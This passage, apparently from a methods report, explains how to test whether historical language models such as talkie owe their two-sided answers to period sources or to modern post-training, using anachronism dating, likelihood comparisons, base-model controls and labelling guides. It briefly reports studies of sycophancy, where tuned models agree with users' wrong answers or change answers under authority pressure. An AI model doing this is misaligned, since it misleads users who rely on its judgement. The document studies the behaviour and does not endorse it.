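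Neither test counts invented authorities. But a model that has learned the form "Lord So-and-so contends" and retained few facts will probably supply whatever name sounds likely. Levine and colleagues print a milder example. Asked about laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed, talkie named the real Emergency Banking Act but dated it to 1935, two years late.

The tester should check whether the person existed, wrote before the cutoff and held the view. The last check catches the most plausible errors. A model might well list John Stuart Mill among the opponents of hanging, since he was a liberal reformer, but in 1868 he spoke in the House of Commons for keeping the death penalty for the worst murders. The model has not necessarily invented a name that the tester can't trace, because many Victorians wrote under initials or pen-names. The Wellesley Index, which identifies contributors to 45 major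 periodicals, can settle some of these cases.

A false name should still count as level 1 on the scale, with the error marked separately. The model has learned to credit arguments to particular people, which is evidence about its form of argument. But a historian can't use the answer as evidence of what the named person thought.

### When the prompt asks for "the arguments"

A person asked for the arguments about capital punishment will probably describe two unnamed camps, and a model will probably do the same, whether or not it was trained with a modern judge. Both have been asked to survey the arguments without being asked who makes them.

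Experiments with modern models show that neutrality depends on the task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compared models writing answers, judging answers and debating. On controversial questions, they were generally most neutral when writing answers, and nearly all became less neutral in debate. When Triedman and Shmatikov told models to pick a side, models other than Claude Opus 4 declined only 0.2 per cent of the time on average. Both experiments measured neutrality rather than attribution, but a model that has to argue for one side has less reason to present both views as other people's.

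The tester can measure the effect of the request by asking the same model in three ways:

1. What are the arguments about capital punishment?
2. Should the law retain capital punishment?
3. How would an English barrister writing in 1868 answer that question?

The third version borrows from Underwood and colleagues, who attach a date and a type of author or book to every question because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now. It calls for one person's opinion, so unnamed camps in the answers would be surprising. If unnamed camps appear only in answers to the first version, the wording of the prompt is enough to explain them. If they are just as common in answers to the second, the prompt is a less likely cause, and the tester can compare those answers with correspondence columns. Answers to the first version are better compared with Askew's entries and the debate briefs, whose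 compilers also set out arguments for others to use.

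## Are the phrases and ideas too modern?

An answer can name Beccaria and report his views correctly but still use wording that would have puzzled a reader in 1913. These anachronisms come in three kinds, some much easier for a tester to prove than others. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| A word or sense from after the cutoff | No opinion of the gallows can be value-free. | The earliest known use of "value-free" is from 1916. |
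| An old word at a modern frequency | The question of the gallows is a nuanced one. | Writers before 1913 had the word but rarely used it. |
| A modern idea in period words | No man's opinion of the gallows is worthier than another's, and each must choose for himself. | Nothing in the vocabulary |

### What a first date can settle

Even linguists can misjudge a word's age. Language Log's *Mistakeholders* (2010) called "stakeholders" a 25-year-old piece of management jargon. A reader replied that the Oxford English Dictionary has the word from 1708, for the person who holds the money in a bet, and from 1821, for someone with an interest in the success of a system, as in The Times's "stakeholders in one system of liberty, property, laws, morals, and national prosperity". Lumen Learning's *What Is a Stakeholder?* traces the management sense to a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute,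 about the groups without whose support a company would cease to exist. A historical model could therefore call landowners stakeholders in the constitution without modern influence. If it recommends consulting "prisoners, families and other stakeholders", modern influence is much more likely.

The table covers twelve candidates. Several of the dates come from Merriam-Webster's entries for *Stakeholder*, *Nuanced*, *Multifaceted*, *Value judgment* and *Value-free*. The date for "lived experience" comes from Grammarphobia's *The life of a lived experience* (2021), and the date for "politically correct" comes from *politically correct / PC* (2022).

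| Word or phrase | Earliest known use | Does the date make it a marker? |
|---|---|---|
| genocide | 1944 | Yes, for cutoffs of 1913 and 1930 |
| value-free | 1916 | Yes for 1913, no for 1930 |
| value judgment | 1889 | No |
| racism | 1889, spelt "raceism" | No |
| nuanced | 1881 | No, but the word was rare |
| multifaceted | 1870 | No |
| lived experience | Late nineteenth century or before | No, though its use has changed |
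| politically correct | Late eighteenth century | Only in its later sense |
| stakeholder | 1708 | Only in the management sense |
| primary driver | Both words are old | No, but the pair was rare before 1960 |
| diverse perspectives | Both words are old | No |
| it is important to note | All the words are old | No |

Ten of the twelve are useless as proof for a 1913 cutoff if the tester goes by the date of the word alone. The last three usually don't have their own dictionary entries, so only a search of period texts can show how common they were.

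Even the useful dates are provisional. Merriam-Webster's *Time Traveler* dates each word by the earliest recorded use of the oldest sense defined in its entry. The modern sense may be much younger, as with "stakeholder", and the word itself may turn out to be older. Shapiro (2025), in *Major Antedating of "Racism"*, added citations of "raceism" from 1889 and 1902. Dictionaries can also disagree. Etymonline's *nuanced* entry dates the word to 1896, fifteen years later than Merriam-Webster does. A word first recorded two or three years after a model's cutoff is weak evidence, because it may yet turn up in an earlier book in the model's training data.

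### Old words at a modern rate

Etymonline also quotes a writer in Scribner's Magazine who, in January 1911, was shocked to find "nuanced" in a Cambridge history of English literature and asked whether English now had a verb "to nuance". A model with a 1913 cutoff could have learned the word, but should use it about as rarely as its sources did.

Underwood and colleagues give a subtler example in *Chronologic*. A medical textbook of 1888 says that the "real cause" of the flow of blood is the stroke of the ventricle. A modern model wrote that the "primary driver" is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Every word in the modern sentence existed in 1888. But "real cause" was much more common in the nineteenth century, and it implies a single cause, while "primary driver" leaves room for others. A word's frequency can thus reflect a change in how people explain things.

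Post-training seems to produce some of the words that modern models favour. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest.

| Word | Base model, uses per million words | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
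| multifaceted | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors too. The ratios for individual words are less exact than they look, because a rate of 0.6 per million in about two million words means only one or two uses. The same list of more frequent words includes "radar" and "theanine", a compound found in tea.

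Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They made pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words and one with few, and recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between them. After careless raters were excluded, the rest picked the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time. Even this slight preference could lead a preference-tuned model to overuse the words. However, talkie was trained with a language model as the judge, and its ratings may differ from those of the people in the study.

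A model may also favour a meaning rather than a particular word. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes Juzek's comparison of GPT-4.1 with human writers in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the model overused a verb like "emphasise". A historical model with a modern judge might likewise write "lay stress upon" too often, and a tester who searched only for "underscore" would miss it.

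Lists of overused words are more useful for some kinds of writing than others. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human text and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5 per cent of them. The word might help to identify a machine-written story, but it is no use for judging an answer about the death penalty.

To judge a phrase, the tester needs its rate in period texts of the same genre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nuanced" occurs once in ten million words of the baseline and "it is important to note" five times in a million. A set of 200 answers with 150 words each contains 30,000 words, so the expected counts are

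- nuanced: 30,000 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.003
- it is important to note: 30,000 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.15

Two answers with "nuanced" would be very suspicious, even though the word is old enough to appear in period text. One answer with "it is important to note" would mean little, but ten would need explaining. Models tend to repeat phrases within an answer, so the tester should count how many answers contain a phrase, not how many times it occurs.

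### Modern ideas in period words

"Lived experience" is an old phrase that has taken on a new meaning. In the nineteenth century it meant something a person had lived through rather than learned second-hand. Some translators of German philosophers also chose it as a technical term for *Erlebnis*, as a discussion in Language Log's *Lived Experience* (2025) mentions. Prospect (2016) describes a newer use, which implies that the person who had the experience has special or even exclusive authority to speak on a subject. A historical model could express the newer idea without the phrase, for instance by writing that none but the condemned may pronounce upon the gallows.

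A dictionary won't help with such a sentence, so the tester has to restate the idea plainly and look for period replies that express it in any words. The first two columns of the next table are invented, and the third gives the nearest precedents among the period sources already described.

| Modern idea | In period words | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Every perspective deserves respect. | Each opinion of the gallows has an equal claim upon our reverence. | The Girl's Own Paper on religious persons who disagree |
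| The choice is personal. | Let every man settle the matter of the gallows for himself. | The law that excused conscientious objectors to vaccination |
| An adviser should not influence you. | It would ill become me to sway your judgment. | A judge who leaves the verdict to the jury |

None of these precedents matches exactly. The editor's respect, for example, extended only to religious persons, and the judge withheld his opinion because the law left the decision to the jury. A tester should therefore check whether period writers applied the idea to the same kind of question, and for the same reason. If a reasonable search finds nothing, the idea is suspicious, though a small baseline can easily miss a rare opinion.

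Research on climate records suggests why it isn't enough to remove modern words. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had six modern models read German passages from five centuries and rate the temperature on a scale from −3 to 3. The models' errors shifted towards warmer ratings in later passages, by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century. The trend hardly changed when they deleted explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and retested four of the models. They think the models were applying a present-day assumption about warming. The effect was small, and the old spelling could still have helped the models to guess the period. But a modern judge reading a historical model's answers may have a similar problem, because it can rate a modern way of settling a question more highly even if every word in the answer is Victorian.

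### Comparing the probabilities of two models

A likelihood test measures how well a whole passage fits period prose, without a list of suspicious words. It needs a historical base model and its modern twin, a model with the same design and training compute but trained on recent web text. talkie-lm provides such a twin for talkie. Each model assigns a probability to the passage, and the tester calculates

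D = (log₂ P_H − log₂ P_M) / B

where P_H is the probability under the historical model, P_M the probability under the twin, and B the length of the passage in bytes. In plain English text, one byte is one character. Dividing by bytes makes passages of different lengths comparable, and it works even if the models divide text into different tokens. If D is positive, the historical model found the passage more probable.

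Levine and colleagues applied the same measurement to one model at a time. They scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events and found that talkie's surprise per byte rose for events after its cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Other evidence suggests that talkie and its twin differ in how well they predict period prose. In Underwood and colleagues' probability test, the base version of talkie chose the authentic completion for 39.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the twin did so for 18.2 per cent. They explain that when the completions are long, the choice depends largely on style, and a modern model may assign a higher probability to modern wording than to the authentic text.

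In an invented example, an answer about the gallows is 200 bytes long and has a log probability of −220 under the historical model and −240 under the twin.

D = (−220 + 240) / 200 = 0.10

The difference of 20 bits means that the historical model assigned the passage about a million times (2²⁰) the probability that the twin did. This seems to favour a period origin, but the ratio does not give the odds that the framing comes from the period, because the twin represents general web text, and a historical model with modern post-training writes quite differently.

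The tester therefore has to compare the answer's score with the scores of authentic passages. Suppose that 100 passages about hanging from the same decades have a median score of 0.30, and only four score below 0.10. The answer is then unusually modern for its subject, even though its score is positive. Underwood and colleagues use this kind of comparison for a program that estimates when a text was written. They point out that we learn little from a guess of 1907 for a passage meant to be from 1880 until we know what the program guesses for real passages from 1880. They rank each answer among authentic passages of similar length published within ten years of the target date.

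Several things besides period can move the score:

- **Scanning errors.** The historical model learned from scanned pages and may find "tbe" for "the" less surprising than its twin does. Errors in the authentic passages would then raise their scores and make a clean answer look modern by comparison. Errors also slow learning. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or about 70 per cent after simple cleaning.
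- **Subject.** talkie-lm warns that the two sets of training text differ in subject matter as well as in date. If the web text contains more discussion of capital punishment, the twin may predict a passage about it better in any style.
- **Genre.** A sermon and a recipe from the same year can score very differently, because old books and web pages contain different amounts of each.
- **The author.** If talkie wrote the answer, its own base model will probably find the wording familiar, including any part that a modern judge encouraged.

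In the example, correcting the scanning errors might lower the median of the authentic passages from 0.30 to 0.12, and the answer would then look ordinary. The corrections need care, because Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription systems tend to insert modern facts into old texts. To allow for talkie's usual way of writing, the tester can also score some of its answers to questions that have nothing to do with balance, such as how to preserve plums, and see whether its answers about hanging look more modern than those.

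The test measures wording better than argument. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet rewrite a modern test of everyday reasoning as if for readers before 1800, so that cookies became biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Claude's imitation of old prose was enough to change both scores, although the tasks were meant to be equally difficult. A contaminated answer in good period style might similarly get a reassuring value of D.

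### One modern word, or none

A clear anachronism is strong evidence that modern material got into the model, but it may have leaked in through the pretraining data. Luo and colleagues mention that TimeCapsuleLLM, which has had no conversational training, still produces "Digitized by Google". The anachronism and the balance can also have separate sources. For example, an answer might take the term "value-free" from a misdated journal and the two columns of arguments from Askew.

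A second set of invented numbers shows how unequal the evidence is. Suppose that 8 per cent of answers whose framing comes from modern post-training contain a clear anachronism, and that 0.5 per cent of other answers contain one because of leakage. If the two origins are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a modern origin changes as follows.

| Clear anachronism in the answer? | Calculation | Probability of a modern origin |
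|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.005) | 94% |
| No | 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.995) | 48% |

Finding no anachronism lowers the probability only from 50 to 48 per cent, because most contaminated answers don't contain one either. If leakage were worse and 4 per cent of the other answers had an anachronism, finding one would raise the probability only to 67 per cent.

Modern models can also learn to avoid sounding modern. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914. A program that dates prose placed most of the continuations near the present, even when the prompt included twenty period examples. After further training on about two thousand period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced text that the program dated almost exactly like the originals, even though the model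 still had everything it had learned from the modern web.

The word filter on TypewriterLM's training answers has the same limit, since it can keep out "stakeholders" but not a modern idea expressed in period words.

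## Using models without post-training as a control

A modern idea in period words may be undetectable in any single answer, but a tester can still detect its effect by comparing the finished model with its base model. Both were trained on the same old books and the same leaked text, but no modern judge has scored the base model's answers. If the base model gives both sides in 20 per cent of its answers to a set of questions and the finished model does so in 35 per cent, post-training added 15 percentage points.

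A period baseline can't isolate the effect of post-training. A model may differ from a sample of old magazines because its corpus contained more sermons, or because it learned the corpus badly. Comparing the same model with and without post-training avoids this problem because both versions share those faults. But a base model doesn't answer questions, so the tester has to lead it into an answer, and how they do so can change the result.

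### Leading a base model into an answer

A conversational model relies on a chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins. According to *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)*, talkie's base model has no such template, and users have to give it plain text, which it continues. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen base model produced gibberish when its prompts contained these markers, so adding them anyway may not help.

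The tester therefore writes the opening of a document that would naturally continue with an answer. The openings below are invented and ask about striking a child, a question most published writers of the period treated as settled.

| Frame | Text for the base model to continue | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence column | ANXIOUS MOTHER.—You ask whether a parent does right to strike a disobedient child. | A ruling from the editor |
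| Essay title | WHETHER A PARENT DOES RIGHT TO STRIKE A DISOBEDIENT CHILD. | An argument that ends in a verdict |
| Motion | The question before the Society was, "That a parent does right to strike a disobedient child." | Speeches on each side |

A motion implies that somebody opposed it, so this frame can make a settled question look open. The next table, also invented, shows how much the choice of frame could matter.

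| Frame | Base model gives both sides | Finished model gives both sides | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence column | 8% | 20% | 12 |
| Essay title | 22% | 34% | 12 |
| Motion | 30% | 51% | 21 |
| Average | 20% | 35% | 15 |

A tester who compared the base model's motions with the finished model's correspondence replies would see balance fall by 10 points, even though it rose within each frame.

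There is some evidence that frames have large effects on other features of an answer. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 questions with the wrong descriptions of author and date attached, its score for writing passages on request fell from 68.0 to 54.3 out of 100. GPT-5.4 follows instructions much better than talkie's base model does, so the effect on talkie could be smaller.

The comparison can then go as follows.

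1. Write every question in all three frames before looking at any output.
2. Give each frame to the base model as plain text, and sample the same number of continuations from each.
3. Cut every continuation at the same length, or earlier if a new heading or correspondent begins.
4. Give the finished model the same words twice, once as plain text and once inside its chat template.
5. Discard continuations that don't address the question, using one rule for both models, and report how many there were.
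6. Mix the remaining answers for labelling, then calculate the rise for each frame and each group of questions.

Both models should run from downloaded files, because a public website's hidden instructions or moderation filter may change the answers.

Running the finished model once on plain text and once inside its chat template separates the effect of the wording from that of the chat format. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes a similar check. Its base model needed plain statements instead of a user's turn, so the researchers also gave the tuned model those statements, inside its usual template. Suppose a finished historical model gives both sides in 24 per cent of its answers as plain text and 35 per cent inside the template, while the base model does so in 20 per cent. Post-training produced the whole 15-point rise, since the base model never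 learned the format, but testing both models only on plain text would have shown just 4 of those points.

Many of the base model's continuations will be useless. Underwood and colleagues scored talkie's base version at 12.6 and its conversational version at 32.9 on writing passages to order. If long, two-sided continuations wander off the subject more often than short rulings do, discarding the failures will make the base model look less balanced than it is. Putting two or three genuine period replies before the question may reduce failures, but the model may copy their balance as well as their layout. The replies should therefore concern undisputed matters, such as cleaning brushes, and the finished model should get the same ones.

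The two versions may also write in the style of different decades. When Underwood and colleagues asked for prose of a particular date, a program that dates text placed the base version's answers 30.2 years too late on average and the conversational version's 12.6 years too late. That fits Breen's impression that the conversational version sounds more Victorian. If period writers wrote balanced arguments on a question more often in the 1920s than in the 1890s, some of the difference between the models would come from this gap in dates and not from a modern judge. Naming a year in the frame won't fully correct the gap, so the tester should check which decade the answers seem to come from.

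### When two stages have opposite effects

The difference between the base and finished models combines the effects of every step of post-training. For talkie, those steps include tuning on period manuals and tuning with a modern judge. Suppose a tester had 200 answers from the model at each of three points, with these invented rates of balance.

| Point in training | Answers that give both sides | Change in points |
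|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | |
| After tuning on period manuals | 12% | −8 |
| After preference tuning with a modern judge | 35% | +23 |

Comparing only the first and last rows gives a rise of 15 points, which understates the effect of the modern step by 8 points. The manuals had first taught the model to give directions, and the modern step then added 23 points.

Chance could also account for part of either figure. The 95 per cent margin on the rise of 15 points is

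1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.086

or about 9 points either way, so the rise could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The margin on the 23 points is about 8. Quadrupling the number of answers would halve these margins.

The formula is valid for 200 independent answers. If the answers come from ten questions asked 20 times each, a tester who wants to generalise to other questions should calculate the rise for each question and measure how much the rises vary. If the ten rises had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin on the average rise would be about 14 points. Adding questions would then narrow the margin more than collecting more answers to the same ones. None of these margins accounts for labelling errors.

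The contamination rate may also be higher than 23 per cent, because preference tuning could have given modern framing to some of the 12 per cent of answers that would have been balanced anyway. If the modern step caused the whole change, it produced or reshaped the two-sided form of between 23 and 35 per cent of all answers. Answers that give a modern verdict, such as a flat yes on votes for women, would add to that share.

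Some of the 23 points may be due to the model losing what it learned from the manuals, rather than to the judge's preferences. Further training of any kind could weaken the model's tendency to give directions and let the rate drift back towards 20 per cent. A developer could test this by repeating the preference tuning with the judge's choices shuffled at random. If the rate still rose from 12 to 18 per cent, only the other 17 points would be due to the judge's preferences.

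### Which checkpoints are public

Outsiders can't run the full three-point comparison on talkie because its developers have released the base model, the finished conversational version and the modern twin, but no version tuned only on the manuals. The conversational version's weights file is named "rl-refined", which suggests that the weights were saved after the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Base version | Version between stages | Finished version |
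|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | Public | None public | Public |
| TypewriterLM | Public | None needed; each version had one stage of tuning | Two public |
| GPT-1900 | Public | None needed for the version Luo and colleagues tested | Public |
| OLMo 2 7B, a modern model | Public | Public, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning | Public |

Luo and colleagues list the public versions of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 that they tested. Comparing GPT-1900 with and without tuning is useful because the tuned version learned from answers by modern models, with no period manuals to offset their influence.

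OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has no historical cutoff, but *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate checkpoints for each training stage of several OLMo models. A tester could use them to practice the method and to see whether instruction tuning or preference tuning adds more both-sides framing to a modern model.

Someone could also try to rebuild talkie's missing version by tuning the base model on period manuals. Levine and colleagues name four of the books they used, but as of May 2026 talkie's developers had published none of their datasets, so the copy would be approximate.

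An unofficial version of talkie could instead be used to test whether a method can detect modern influence. In *talkie-box*, N8Programs describes tuning the base model on an invented persona and then on responses that Claude preferred, which gave it "slightly more modern-day preferences". A method that found no modern influence in this version would probably be too weak to trust elsewhere. The version is an imperfect test for balanced framing, though, because N8Programs expects it to adopt the views of a 1930s progressive, who might have had very firm opinions.

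### A new habit or a stronger old one

Experiments on modern models support using the base version as a guide to its training text. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. They measured how well each model predicted real human replies and its own. The base models predicted both about equally well. The tuned models predicted their own replies very well but human replies much less well, which suggests that tuning had moved them away from the way people write.

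This evidence comes from chat and task dialogue, not from essays on moral questions. The researchers also told the tuned models to simulate a user but gave the base models only the dialogue so far, so that instruction could account for some of the difference in what the models wrote.

Other work suggests that post-training often strengthens what a base model can already do. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined the parts of Llama 3.1 that lead it to agree with a user's wrong answer. The ten strongest early parts in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, more than double the 0.051 for the same parts in the base model.

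*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports mixed results from comparing a Qwen base model with the tuned model on questions that invited introspection. The word "understanding" appeared in 16 per cent of the base model's answers and 34 per cent of the tuned model's. "Philosophy" appeared in under 9 per cent of the base model's answers, too few to distinguish from noise, and 34 per cent of the tuned model's. But the base model got plain prompts and the tuned model got chat prompts, so the format may account for part of both differences.

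*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns for traits such as sycophancy form early in pretraining, and that each stage of post-training changes how the model expresses them. Patterns taken from a base model could still steer the finished model.

If balance behaves similarly, a rise from 20 to 35 per cent may only mean that post-training made old forms, such as Askew's columns, more common. To find out whether a form is new, the tester has to compare its features in the two models' two-sided answers. For instance, if appeals to the reader's own values appeared in 1 of the base model's 40 two-sided answers and 30 of the finished model's 70, post-training would have changed the kind of balance as well as the amount.

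### What the modern twin adds

The modern twin of talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, and has had no official post-training. Comparing it with talkie's base model helps show how much balance comes from training text, and is particularly useful for judging leakage. If the twin rarely produces the modern form of a two-sided answer despite training only on web text, a small amount of leaked modern text is unlikely to be why talkie produces it. If the twin produces that form often, leakage remains a possible source.

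The twin is an imperfect match. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. The twin's training data also differs in subject matter and scanning errors, and some of its web pages may contain replies copied from chat assistants.

The comparison also lacks a fourth model, a twin with talkie's post-training. The table uses invented rates of balance to show what this model could add.

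| Pretraining text | Base model | After talkie's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old books and newspapers | 20% | 35% |
| Recent web text | 25% | 60%, if the model existed |

With these numbers, the same post-training adds 15 points to the historical model and 35 to the twin, so pretraining on old books would seem to limit modern both-sides framing. If the twin rose only to 40 per cent, both models would have gained 15 points, and the effect of post-training would not seem to depend on the pretraining text.

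Jiminator, an independent developer, has started to build something like the missing model. *talkie-web-13b-it-dpo (partial checkpoint)* describes tuning the twin on examples and then on the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge used for talkie. The published version stops at step 1,500 of 4,000, and Jiminator doesn't say whether the examples matched talkie's, so the model's rate of balance can't fill the empty place in the table. But a complete pair is feasible, since Featherless' *talkie 1930 coder* describes a programming model built from the historical base and a companion built from the twin with the same training recipe.

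bigsnarfdude ran the small test of how easily a cited authority changes a model's answers on all three official talkie models. Under the most adversarial wording, the conversational version changed 11 of its 30 answers, the historical base 5 and the twin 4.

The design is useful because all three models faced the same items, and the blogger swapped the order of the options to check whether position explained the changes. But the difference between 11 and 5 is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 22 if the items are independent, and the two base models differ by only one answer. The blogger attributes the increase after post-training to preference tuning, but establishing that would require a version tuned only on the manuals. The test also measures whether a model changes its answer under pressure, which is different from giving both sides.

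### TypewriterLM as a contrast

TypewriterLM is a comparison with less modern influence, because the words of its training answers come from sources published before 1913. Suppose, again with invented rates, that its rate of balance rose from 18 to 20 per cent while talkie's rose from 20 to 35. Talkie's judge would then be a more likely cause of the larger rise than conversational training in general. The models differ in size and corpus, so the tester should compare the rises rather than the final rates. The rise in GPT-1900 would also be useful, since modern models wrote its training answers freely.

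Post-training with less modern influence does not necessarily change a model less. Luo and colleagues measured how well each version of TypewriterLM predicted descriptions of events before its cutoff, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The base model averaged 1.235. Tuning on the large set of 287,860 pairs left this almost unchanged at 1.227, but tuning on the small set of 1,030 raised it to 1.958. For talkie, the figure rose from 1.138 to 1.320.

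The small set may have had more effect because the model trained on it for fifteen passes, compared with one for the large set. If the version tuned on the small set presented both sides more often, the cause could be this repetition rather than anything modern in the questions Claude wrote. The version tuned on the large set is therefore the safer contrast with talkie. That version is also a weak assistant, so a tester should discard its irrelevant answers by the same rule used for the other models' answers.

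### Leaked text in the base model

A base model hasn't been trained with a modern judge, but its training data may still include modern text. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with a program that looked for anachronistic word sequences, but some later documents still got through. They attribute the answer about Franklin Roosevelt's laws to the current model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. However, Luo and colleagues also got the current conversational version to date the New Deal to 1933.

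TypewriterLM's leak about Czecho-Slovakia probably came from misdated volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Its leak about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from misdated volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The first version of TypewriterLM gave the civil rights answer, and the second did not exactly reproduce it. The second version's answer about the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, has no known source in the corpus.

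The recall scores given earlier come from HISTORY-EVENT, which Luo and colleagues also used to measure leaks. It started with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They removed events whose descriptions contained a year and events that a modern model couldn't explain and date, which left 1,744. The same modern model then graded the historical models' answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed standard didn't require the year. A correct answer shows knowledge if the event came before the model's cutoff, but suggests a leak if it came after.

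| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, conversational | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

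On the relaxed standard, talkie's base model showed knowledge of about 3 of the 1,025 later events, and the conversational version showed knowledge of about 9. The other 6 may not have come from post-training. The base model could explain so few events from before 1931 that it would probably have failed to explain most of the later events covered in its training data. Its leakage score is low partly because it is bad at answering questions, so a tester should look for leaks in the conversational version too.

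Measuring surprise avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to answer anything. Luo and colleagues found that talkie's base model had an average surprise of 1.138 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.605 for events after it, as we would expect if most later text had been kept out. A few leaked documents could still go unnoticed in an average, and neither test measures whether the model argues in modern ways.

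Leakage does not necessarily spoil the comparison between the versions with and without post-training. If leaked text adds 3 points to the balance rate of both, those points cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the rise still measures what post-training added. But the judge may give higher scores to the leaked way of arguing, so that post-training makes it more common. The rise would then come from both the leakage and the judge, and cleaning the corpus might reduce it even if the judge stayed the same.

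The base model's rate is harder to interpret. Suppose it gives both sides in 20 per cent of its replies in the correspondence frame, compared with 5 per cent of replies in matched columns from real magazines. The gap could come from modern text in misdated volumes, from a corpus full of debates, or from the model merging two partisan writers into one reply. Retraining the base model without the misdated volumes would test the first explanation. Without retraining, the tester can search the corpus for phrases from the model's two-sided replies and check the real publication dates of the volumes that contain them.

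## Labelling answers with readers and automatic judges

Comparing a finished model with its base model only works if labellers judge both models' answers in the same way. The signs of modern framing can conflict, and two readers may weigh them differently. With a written guide, labellers answer the same questions in the same order. The tester can then check their labels on texts of known origin.

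### Three labels and the order of questions

Readers and automatic judges label each answer "period balance", "trained framing" or "cannot tell". Without "cannot tell", they would have to guess when they had little evidence, and nobody could later distinguish those guesses from labels based on evidence.

For each answer, the labeller asks:

1. Does it set out opposing views on the question? If not, mark it as one-sided or as no answer, and stop.
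2. Does it reach a verdict? If not, what reason does it give?
3. Who is said to hold each view, and does the narrator take a side?
4. Is any phrase or idea too modern?
5. Do period replies treat the same kind of question in the same way?

Labellers should write down what they find at each step before choosing a label, because a first impression that an answer sounds like a chatbot can affect what they notice. They should not know whether an answer came from a base model, a finished model or a magazine. For the fifth step they need a reference set of period replies, which the tester keeps separate from any period replies mixed in with the answers being labelled.

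An answer counts as period balance if the reference set contains a close match and nothing in the answer is too modern. It counts as trained framing if there is no close match and the answer shows at least one sign that is many times more common in modern answers than in period ones. Every other answer counts as "cannot tell", with a note on whether the signs conflict or the answer is too short to show any. One-sided answers need their own count, since a flat yes on votes for women can be modern too.

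### Two borderline answers

Both answers below are invented. The first replies to the question of whether Parliament should forbid vivisection.

> The enemies of the practice urge that no gain to medicine can excuse the torment of a living creature; its friends, that a surgeon who has not learned upon the dog must learn upon the patient. We shall not pronounce between them until the Royal Commission has told us what cures these experiments have produced.

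This answer resembles modern framing in that it gives no verdict and its narrator stands outside two unnamed camps of equal standing. But the narrator is waiting for evidence and names the body that will supply it. The label is period balance if the reference set includes two editors who put off judging vivisection until a commission reported, and "cannot tell" without them.

The second answer is about whether a parent does right to strike a disobedient child.

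> Many worthy parents hold that to spare the rod is to do the child an injury; others, no less affectionate, believe that a blow teaches nothing but fear. Every household must be guided by its own principles.

The wording is old, but again the answer gives no verdict and doesn't name the camps. An appeal to the reader's principles would normally be strong evidence of modern training, but it is weaker here because period writers did leave some decisions about a man's own child to him. Suppose the reference set has an editor who lets a mother decide how severely to punish, but none who leaves open whether to punish at all. That precedent is similar but not a close match, so the label is "cannot tell". If the answer had ended "There is no one right answer for every family", and the tester had found that phrase eight times as common in trained answers, the label would be "trained framing".

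### Combining the signs

The tester can check such decisions using odds. Before reading an answer, the tester takes the probability that it has trained framing and divides it by the probability that it does not. For each sign found in the answer, the tester then multiplies these odds by how many times more common the sign is in trained answers than in period ones.

| Evidence in the second answer | Ratio | Odds | Probability of trained framing |
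|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 | 30% |
| Withheld verdict | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Unnamed camps | 3 | 2.57 | 72% |
| "No one right answer", if present | 8 | 20.6 | 95% |

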